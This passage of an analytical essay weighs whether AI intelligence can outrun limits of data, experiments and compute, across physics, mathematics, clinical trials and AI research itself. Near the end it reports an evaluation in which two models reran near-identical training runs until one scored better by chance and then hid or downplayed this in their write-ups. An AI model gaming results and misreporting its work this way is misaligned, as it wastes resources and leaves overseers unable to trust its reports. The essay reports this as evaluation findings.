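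Yudkowsky accepts that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit is very high, since twenty bits are enough in principle to pick out one theory from a million, and each picture in his story contains over four million bits.

However, bits help only if the competing theories disagree about them. For any two theories A and B,

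odds of A against B after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true).

If both theories predict the same video, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how long the video is or how clever the viewer is.

A physicist who blogs as titotal applies this kind of reasoning to the apple. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a meter apart would each move only about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds because of the other's gravity. A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. The video would therefore fit Newton's theory no better than it fits the theory that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Titotal points out in *could a superintelligence deduce* that these explanations also look simpler, because they don't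 require an enormous unseen planet. Distinguishing general relativity from Newton's theory would be harder still. The two pictures that titotal invites readers to study, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made with software that contains neither theory.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky says only that the superintelligence would have general relativity on its list of hypotheses, perhaps well below Newton's theory, whereas titotal asks whether it would have good reason to believe the theory. With enough computing power, an AI could list general relativity among countless other theories without any data. But to use the theory to design something, the AI would need a reason to prefer it to the others.

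The story supports titotal's view more than its moral suggests. After the first picture, two theories remain, and the whole world can't decide between them in ten years of work, but the first 128 bits of the second picture settle the question.

Amodei thinks particle physics is in much the same position. Physicists have invented many theories but lack the accelerator data to choose among them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

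The writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he argues that no mind could work out how cells age by reading everything published so far, because the necessary data haven't been collected yet. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A fast simulation would still have to be checked against real cells or particles.

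Kelly is right about questions that can't be answered without a new observation, but seems too quick to assume that most questions are like that. The fish oil trial, for example, began with reading existing research. Kelly also mocks a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours. AI has since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, though it learned from decades of laboratory measurements.

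### Getting more from each experiment

Ingenuity can reduce the number of experiments needed to answer some questions. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 genes causes some effect. A biologist who switches off one gene at a time will need about 500 experiments on average to find it. A biologist who can switch off many at once can test half of the remaining candidates each time and find the gene in ten experiments. Yudkowsky's limit also applies here. An experiment with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities, so even a superintelligence would need about ten.

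A greater intelligence could learn more from an experiment that has more possible results. Genome sequencing, for example, produces millions of data points from one sample, and Amodei lists it among the discoveries that have driven progress in biology. A new instrument can therefore help more than choosing better experiments with the old one.

Cavendish's measurement of gravity, an example titotal uses, shows what a well-designed experiment can achieve. Watching apples in a breeze doesn't show how masses attract each other. In 1798 Henry Cavendish hung a rod with small balls at its ends from a thin wire, placed heavy lead balls nearby, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out drafts. The rod turned very slightly, by an amount that depended on the attraction between the balls. Cavendish could measure this without observing the planets, but he still needed lead, wire and a quiet building.

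Biologists often doubt AI on the grounds that it can analyze data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei thinks they picture the wrong kind of AI. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that also chooses the experiments, directs people or laboratory robots to run them, and invents new ways to measure things. This is a fair answer to the complaint about bad data. Such an AI would make data easier to obtain, but biology would still need the data and the laboratories that produce them.

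### How many patients does a trial need?

Clinical trials show how far intelligence can reduce the need for data, because statisticians can calculate how many patients a trial requires. Suppose that a fraction p₁ of patients die without a new drug and p₂ die with it. If half of the patients get the drug, the number needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional standards. A drug that has no effect should have only a 5 percent chance of appearing to have one, and a drug that works as well as expected should have an 80 percent chance of passing the test.

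| Deaths with the drug (10% without it) | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 9% | 13,500 |
| 8% | 3,200 |
| 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 130 |

Trials need many patients because luck affects who dies. Among 430 patients with a 10 percent risk of dying, the number of deaths could easily be 37 or 49 instead of 43, which would hide a small benefit. No analyst can tell from the totals alone whether a slightly lower death count is due to the drug or to luck.

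The best way to reduce the number of patients a trial needs is to develop a more effective drug. If deaths fall to 5 percent instead of 8 percent, the trial needs less than a seventh as many patients. Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work. He writes that the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

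Better analysis does less to reduce the number of patients a study needs. If AI could use medical records to explain a quarter of the variation in who dies, researchers could adjust for its predictions and would need about a quarter fewer patients, or 2,400 per group instead of 3,200. Reducing the number much further would require far more accurate predictions of individual deaths.

A better trial design can help more. Suppose AI identifies patients whose risk of dying is 40 percent, and the drug cuts their risk by the same fifth, to 32 percent. The trial then needs only about 560 patients in each group. But it doesn't directly show how well the drug works in milder cases.

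AI could also choose better candidates before any trial begins. If one candidate in ten works, companies run ten trials for each drug that works, and about 22 percent of the drugs that appear to save lives in trials don't. That share falls to 3 percent if half of the candidates work. Companies would waste fewer trials, but each drug would still need its own trial.

Safety is harder to establish than efficacy with few patients. If nobody in a group of n patients has a certain side effect, its frequency could still be as high as about 3/n. A trial of 430 patients, enough to show that a very good drug works, could therefore miss a fatal reaction that affects one patient in 150. Ruling out a reaction that affects one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients, however well the drug works.

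The better cell experiments and simulations that Amodei hopes for could make many trials unnecessary, but researchers would first need human data to show that these methods predict what happens in people.

### Why chaos is so hard to beat

The limit that Amodei calls "intrinsic complexity" is clearest in chaotic systems, such as the weather or three stars that orbit each other. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If it doubles every d days, it is 2^(t/d) times as large after t days, so

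length of a useful forecast = d × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error).

Suppose errors double every two days, we can measure temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and a forecast is useless once it's wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error can double five times before that happens, so the forecast lasts ten days. If thermometers become a thousand times as accurate, the error can double about ten more times, which adds about 20 days. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only about another 20 days.

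The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the formula implies, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't help, since the formula already assumes the forecaster knows the laws exactly. Amodei notes the same problem with extra computing power.

Some problems become twice as hard with each item added, so a computer that is a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Critics of the idea of very powerful AI have used such results to argue that it will hardly outdo people. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this argument ignores other resources AI could use and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. For example, a delivery company only needs shorter routes than its rivals have, not the shortest possible ones, and approximate methods find good routes quickly.

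We can also often work around the limits that chaos puts on prediction. We can forecast that July will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the weather on a given day next year. Someone who can intervene often enough doesn't need a long forecast either. If errors double every two days and a controller corrects them every day, they grow by only about 40 percent between corrections. A pilot in turbulence similarly makes frequent corrections without predicting how the air will move a minute ahead.

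The body is also hard to study because thousands of chemical reactions affect each other, which makes it difficult to change one thing or to see what the change does. Amodei argues that tools such as CRISPR reduce this problem because they let biologists change a single gene and observe the result. How much the body's complexity limits medicine therefore depends on which tools people invent, whereas no tool will make a chaotic system less sensitive to measurement errors.

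### Mathematics, physics and biology in 2026

If a lack of data limits what intelligence can achieve, AI should make the fastest progress in fields that don't need data, such as mathematics, where theorems can be proved from assumptions without measuring anything.

AI has advanced most in mathematics. In September 2026 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

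On one day in October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven produced a result. About 63 percent of the results were full solutions, and most of the rest solved special cases. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, so most of the results did not come from finding exceptions to other people's conjectures.

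Some of these solutions resemble Swanson's discoveries. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. After identifying the trick as a possible approach, the model could prove that it worked, whereas Swanson had to wait two years for a trial.

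The Navier–Stokes result also shows the limits of a field without measurements. It concerns the equations, not real water, which consists of molecules and can't flow infinitely fast. It won't extend a weather forecast by an hour. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them, as has happened with earlier mathematics.

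Theoretical physics lies between mathematics and the laboratory. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first, until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. Without internet access it still got 46 right, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature.

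A second test, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was harder for the five models it covered. The models had to derive published results and then work out what would follow if the theory's conditions were different. They solved 49 to 68 percent of the derivations and, without tools, 19 to 74 percent of the altered problems. Zhang and colleagues graded the steps of each solution, whereas Chandra and colleagues checked only final answers.

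AI agents have not yet made a major breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a good question and found a version of it that can be solved. In their experience, agents choose dull questions and are bad at switching to more promising ones. They stress that these are impressions.

A shortage of data could be another reason. Physicists aim to describe the actual world, and in areas such as particle physics even perfect calculations can't rule out many of the competing theories. With internet access, Astra got only one problem wrong, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. That task is a little like looking for the law behind a set of observations. No other agent solved the problem either, but it also involved a play on words, so it's weak evidence about whether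 AI can find laws.

AlphaFold, a major success of AI in biology, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories and collected in a public database since 1971. Decades of physical modeling had been much less successful. AlphaFold now saves biologists many new measurements, but it could not do so without this earlier data.

A protein's shape is also only one of the things a drug designer needs to know. According to Jones, researchers developing a cancer drug have to learn how chemical changes to the protein affect its activity in the cell, which takes several kinds of specialized equipment. They then need to find a compound that blocks the cancer without doing too much harm, and test it in cells, animals and people. Rentosertib, a lung drug that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, had encouraging results in a 2025 trial,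 but with only 71 patients in four groups, the trial was too small to detect any but large effects.

A good computer model of a cell would let biologists replace some of these experiments. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, argues that the main obstacles to such models are slow experiments and the complexity of living things. Automated laboratories could help with both, since a robot can run experiments day and night and record them all in the same way. Biologists would then have a dataset like the one that made AlphaFold possible, though it would have to include how cells change over time and respond to drugs as well as the shapes of their parts.

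### Is it the data or the checking?

Besides not needing data, mathematics has the advantage that proofs are easy to check. Of OpenAI's results, 42 percent come with a complete proof that the program Lean has verified. When checking is easy, a low success rate is acceptable. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent perhaps $1,000 to $11,000 per result. In drug development, if one candidate in eleven worked and each trial needed 6,400 patients, finding an effective drug would take about 70,000 patients. Companies can also train AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, so fields with easy checking get better AI.

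Mathematics needs few measurements, and its results are easy to check. Fields with only one of these advantages can help show which matters more. Predicting protein structures required many measurements, but researchers could check a prediction against a newly measured structure, and AI did very well. Philosophy needs few measurements, but philosophers rarely agree on whether an argument has succeeded. If AI made as much progress in philosophy as it has in mathematics, that would suggest that needing few measurements matters more. If it didn't, easy checking would look more important, and AI's results in mathematics would be a poor guide to its prospects in any field where wrong answers are hard to recognize.

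### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can make great discoveries from existing knowledge. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) also proposes testing for superintelligence by checking whether an AI can reach insights of this kind.

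This would be a much fairer challenge than Yudkowsky's apple. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the necessary geometry in the 1850s. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. The most important pieces had been published, but Einstein needed four more years to put them together.

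Astronomers had also tried to explain Mercury's orbit with an undiscovered planet, a cloud of dust near the Sun, and a tiny change to Newton's formula. Each could produce the right figure with a suitable choice of mass or exponent. General relativity produced it with nothing to adjust, which was a strong argument in its favor. It also predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Einstein had calculated in 1911. Intelligence was enough to find the theory, but most physicists were convinced only after astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919.

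AI Explorer's *A Thought‑Experiment Challenge* reports that the GPT developer Alec Radford has tried the test with a similar model trained only on physics literature up to 1911. Nobody seems to have announced a success.

A failure would be hard to interpret. There is far less text from before 1911 than current models learn from, so the model might be too weak to do the mathematics, and that wouldn't show that a stronger one lacked the necessary insight. A success would need careful checking too, because a single later textbook misdated in the archive could reveal the answer. So could a hint from a researcher who knows which facts turned out to matter. In 1911 nobody could have known to concentrate on Mercury and ignore the many other anomalies that had ordinary explanations.

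## Is AI research limited by computing power or by intelligence?

AI researchers test an idea by training a model with it and seeing whether the model does better. These experiments sometimes need a vast amount of computing power, but they need little else, and no patients, cells or telescopes. Discoveries in this field can also feed back into research. Unlike a better theory of gravity, which doesn't make physicists any cleverer, a better training method can produce an AI that is better at research, or let a company run more copies of the one it has.

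Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asks how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much thinking power we gain by using thinking power to improve minds. He expected high returns, partly because human brains are only a few times the size of a chimpanzee's but achieve vastly more. This comparison is much stronger evidence about what a larger brain can do than about how hard it is to design one.

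In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains that he expects less from AI's work on AI because intelligence has diminishing marginal returns. But he still expects AI to get smarter quickly. AI could improve itself rapidly and still have to wait for clinical trials, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Whether AI research can speed itself up is a narrower question that depends largely on computing power.

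### Thinking and experiments

AI companies use computing power to run experiments, to train the finished model, and to run the AI systems that help with research. Most of the dispute is about experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat each use as a separate possible bottleneck. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments to concentrate on when AI thinking can replace human thinking.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the search for better algorithms with the equation

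yearly increase in A = constant × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is software efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is cognitive labor from people and AI together. F is a CES function that combines K and L. λ sets the penalty for working in parallel, and φ measures whether past advances make new ones easier or harder.

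Suppose AI can do everything a human AI researcher does, and a company increases the amount of thinking without adding chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, gives chips and thinking equal weight and calculates the fastest possible pace of progress for different values of σ. The same formula gives the pace for smaller increases in thinking.

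| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

The research group Epoch AI argued that a lack of computing power would soon stop this kind of acceleration, using Oberfield and Raval's estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in manufacturing. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

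The ceiling also depends on the choice of equal weights for thinking and experiments. At a σ of 0.71, it is 2.1 if thinking starts with a quarter of the weight and 32 if it starts with three quarters. A company with many chips and few researchers has more to gain from extra thinking than one with the opposite mix. If a company divides its budget well, the weights equal the shares of research spending that go to thinking and to experiments, so its accounts could help narrow the range of possible ceilings.

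### When does progress feed on itself?

Davidson states the feedback condition in terms of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. In the equation above, r equals λ/(1 − φ), as long as φ is below 1.

Suppose for now that experiments don't limit progress. When software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, their extra work produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

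For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If r is a half, they take two, four and eight years. With an r of 2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within three and a half years. That can't happen, because software efficiency must have some limit, but a great deal could change before AI reached it.

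Experiments make the condition harder to meet. Suppose σ is 1 and the exponents are 0.55 for thinking and 0.45 for computing power. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort only 1.46-fold, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With an r of 2, progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, compared with 29 percent less when experiments don't limit research.

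If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and Whitfill and Wu show that growth can explode only if φ is above 1. They find a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for growth to explode. But "explosion" here means acceleration that never ends. With a σ of 0.91, progress could still become dozens of times faster before the ceiling made much difference.

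The evidence on r is also incomplete. Eth and Davidson argue in an earlier Forethought report that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an r above 1. Such estimates are too high if some of the progress attributed to researchers came from having more chips. Suppose staff doubled, computing power for experiments grew eightfold, and software efficiency also grew eightfold. If research effort were measured by staff alone, r would be 3. If it also includes computing power, weighted by the exponents above, research effort doubled 1.9 times and r is about 1.6, which is too low for progress to accelerate on a fixed number of chips.

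A second obstacle discussed in the same report is that training a new generation of AI can take months. A company with four-month training runs can train at most three generations in a row in a year, however fast its AI researchers think, unless it shortens the runs. Davidson and Houlden still see about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

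### What can companies' budgets reveal?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by measuring how much companies' computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. When computing power was 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee, so the two inputs look like good substitutes. But as the best models get larger, a realistic test of a new idea may need more computing power, so in a second version they counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Although chips got cheaper, the largest models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's time. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible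 in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that companies need thinking and large experiments in fixed proportions.

The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power each company used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this means assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. They also control for training compute, so only the number of staff can still vary in the compute-to-staff ratio. The estimate therefore shows that, for a given amount of training compute, companies didn't employ noticeably fewer people when chips were cheap relative to wages. It can't show whether companies replaced people with experiments, because Whitfill and Wu assumed the number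 of experiments was constant.

The first estimate is also inconclusive. Chips became cheaper while AI companies scaled up, but some of that growth probably came from investors' enthusiasm rather than from lower prices. The regression would still count it as substitution. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right.

### How much can a fixed number of chips do?

Forethought's case against a low ceiling rests partly on intuition. With σ at 0.5, trillions of superintelligent researchers could at most double the pace of progress. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible. A ceiling of tenfold or more requires a σ of at least 0.77, and Davidson guesses that the true value is between 0.83 and 1, but admits that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

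But the economic estimates are weak evidence too. They come from fairly small changes in the mix of inputs, and Davidson adds that they measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

AI researchers could also use the chips better. If nine experiments in ten fail, and a good researcher can recognize a failure after a tenth of the run, stopping early allows about five times as many experiments on the same chips. Better ideas would raise the success rate. These gains have a limit, because early stopping saves no computing time on successful experiments and a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. Once AI has made the best possible use of each experiment, progress may slow as new ideas get harder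 to find.

Smaller experiments could save even more computing power. If researchers can predict how a method will work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a constant saving doesn't change σ or the conditions for an explosion. It speeds up progress immediately, but AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests for progress to keep accelerating.

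Davidson's most interesting argument is that more efficient software increases the number of experiments, so they are not a fixed input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability with the same computing power. The obvious reply is that the same improvement also makes the largest models more capable, so the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same.

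Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer frontier-scale experiments, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ near zero. It's weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have partly made up for having fewer experiments.

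In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, which created a small natural experiment. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 percent the following week, while increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, but we would need to know how much they learned from the other models to tell whether that work was a good substitute for experiments on Astra.

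Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent after allowing for compute bottlenecks. Such an explosion would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware.

### From finished tasks to faster research

Late in 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published much more direct evidence on how many research tasks AI can do, how good its research is, and how fast AI is improving.

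OpenAI's November report estimates how often coding agents complete tasks without human help. In October, they completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the agents may have improved by more or less than these figures suggest.

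Anthropic instead measures automation by the share of work that Claude leads, meaning that it does most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

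Even a large rise in automation may speed up research only moderately. Kwa (2026), whose METR colleagues don't all agree, worked through an example. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, σ between coding and other work is 1, and AI helps only with code, each researcher's output rises 2.83-fold (√8). With the exponent of 0.55 on thinking used above, research as a whole speeds up 1.77-fold (2.83^0.55). Doubling the pace would require each researcher to become about 3.5 times as productive.

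Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to put a lower bound on σ between coding and other research tasks. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could at most have doubled their code, because they would have spent all the time saved on the other work. A σ of 0.3 would imply that AI makes coding 114 times as fast and that researchers now spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that AI's code is as useful, line for line, as theirs. If AI's code is nearly twice as long as it needs to be, output per researcher may only have doubled. The σ between thinking and computing power is separate and could still be low.

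OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents less than Kwa's calculation suggests. In a survey for the November report, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep using the best agents. If σ between staff and computing power is 1, these answers imply exponents of about 0.41 for staff and 0.59 for computing power, and a gain from agents of only about 23 percent. This is a rough inference from hypothetical questions, but it suggests that researchers find computing power at least as hard to give up as colleagues.

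### Can AI have the ideas?

Epoch AI's October test measured research quality. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help.

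Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one run scored better by chance, then hid or played down the repetition in their write-ups. This wastes computing power and means people must check every result, so poor judgment can worsen a shortage of chips.

In this test, the models lacked ideas and judgment more than they lacked computing power. But the standard was high, because they were compared with a published success and Owen and Bye didn't count other human researchers' failed attempts. Carrying out a known idea was also difficult. The newer GPT-6 Astra apparently remembered the method from its training and rebuilt part of it, but didn't match the original result. One method is too small a sample to show how often AI could make such discoveries, and both companies have since released stronger models.

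METR found a similar contrast in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are rapidly improving at abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially by METR's time-horizon measure, which tracks task automation. METR also tested models' research judgment by asking them to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful.

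Still, AI might already contribute some ideas. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, though they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

METR's other November study measures the actual speed of progress. Its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic, including test scores of unreleased models, and found that scores on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They judged that AI's help probably explains most of the acceleration. Such judgments are difficult, according to an earlier note from METR (2026), because faster progress becomes visible only once a new model exists, and researchers must then separate AI's contribution from those of people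 and larger training runs.

We can roughly compare this result with the ceilings in the table. Suppose half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from larger training runs, and that progress from larger training runs has continued at its old pace. If AI accounts for two-thirds of the acceleration, it has made algorithmic progress about 2.2 times as fast. That's slightly above the ceiling of 2 for a σ of 0.5 with equal weights, and well below the ceiling of 5.7 for a σ of 0.71. But METR's interval allows for anything from 1.7 to 3.4, and companies have also been adding chips for experiments, which would raise the ceiling. The result makes very strong compute bottlenecks a little less likely, but can't distinguish between the higher values of σ.

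The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR observed no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic's research is limited by a lack of chips or a lack of better ideas.

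## Can intelligence find ways around fixed inputs, and how fast?

An input that limits AI this year may not limit it in ten years. Amodei expects intelligence to find more and more ways around such limits. In his examples, AI could replace a scarce input by using cells in a dish instead of live animals, increase the supply by building a bigger particle accelerator, or reduce the amount needed by making human trials cheaper or fewer. He expects none of the limits to disappear completely, and he expects physical laws to remain absolute limits.

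He writes that the open question is "how fast it all happens and in what order." Without an answer, the claim is hard to dispute, since most people who worry about bottlenecks would agree that some of them loosen eventually. (Dominic Coey's criticism of growth models is similar, but concerns scarce human labor.) There are good reasons in economic theory to expect bottlenecks to loosen, and we can get some idea of how quickly from history.

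### Why substitution is easier in the long run

When the price of an input changes, firms respond more in the long run, when they can adjust everything else, than in the short run. Paul Samuelson called this the Le Chatelier principle, after a rule in chemistry. His version covered small price changes. *The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extended it to large ones, which matters here because the price of AI's work is falling by so much.

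Suppose a laboratory's output is I^0.3 · K^0.3, where I is thinking and K is equipment, and the laboratory sells its results at a fixed price. The price of thinking then halves. If the laboratory can't change its equipment, it buys 2.7 times as much thinking and produces 35 percent more. Extra thinking makes equipment more useful, so once the laboratory can expand, it also buys 68 percent more equipment. It then uses 3.4 times as much thinking and produces 68 percent more than at the start.

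The Le Chatelier principle needs few assumptions about why adjustment is slow. According to *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle* (2025), it holds for inputs that reinforce each other as long as adjustment costs meet a mild condition, roughly that a bigger change never costs less than a smaller one. But the principle gives only the direction of the change, not how long it takes, which could be three years or thirty. Some inputs never become adjustable.

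The laboratory in this example also keeps using the same methods. In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that when an input becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists now call this directed technical change, and the oil shocks of the 1970s are a good test of it.

### Fuel-saving inventions after 1973

*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) studies how easily the American economy can replace fossil fuel with capital and labor, which is measured by σ. An earlier version, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), explains the method. For any value of σ, the researchers could use data on output, fuel and income shares to calculate how efficiently the economy used fuel each year. A σ close to 1 would imply that efficiency jumped up and down with the oil price, so they chose the σ that produces the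 smoothest path for efficiency. It was 0.0044 in the early version and 0.02 in the later one, both practically zero.

If energy earns 5 percent of income and σ is 0.02, a 10 percent cut in the energy supply lowers output by about 4.5 percent. If σ were 1, the same cut would lower output by only 0.5 percent.

Over longer periods, however, economies can find ways to produce more with less fuel. Energy efficiency barely changed between 1949 and 1973, then rose quickly once fuel became expensive. Fossil fuel use per American peaked in the early 1970s and has fallen since, while output per worker has kept growing.

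*Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers who can work either on saving energy or on making capital and labor more productive. With its parameter values, moving a tenth of the researchers to energy raises energy efficiency by about 2.3 percent a year and slows growth in the productivity of capital and labor from 1.6 to about 1.45 percent. At that rate of improvement in energy efficiency, the economy makes up for a 10 percent cut in energy in under five years, although σ hasn't changed.

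Energy's share of income rises and falls with the oil price but shows no obvious long-run trend, as we would expect if σ were 1 in the very long run. Output would then have no long-run ceiling, so an input could limit it tightly in any one year but not over half a century. AI could speed up the adjustment by adding researchers without taking them from other work.

This is encouraging for Amodei, but the evidence covers only one input and mostly one shock. Some of the apparent energy saving may also come from Americans buying more services and importing more goods that take a lot of energy to make. The long-run cost is uncertain too. In the 2012 version, energy's projected share of income eventually reaches nearly half, or just under 30 percent with an alternative source of energy, while in the published paper it stays modest.

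### Electric motors in factories built for steam

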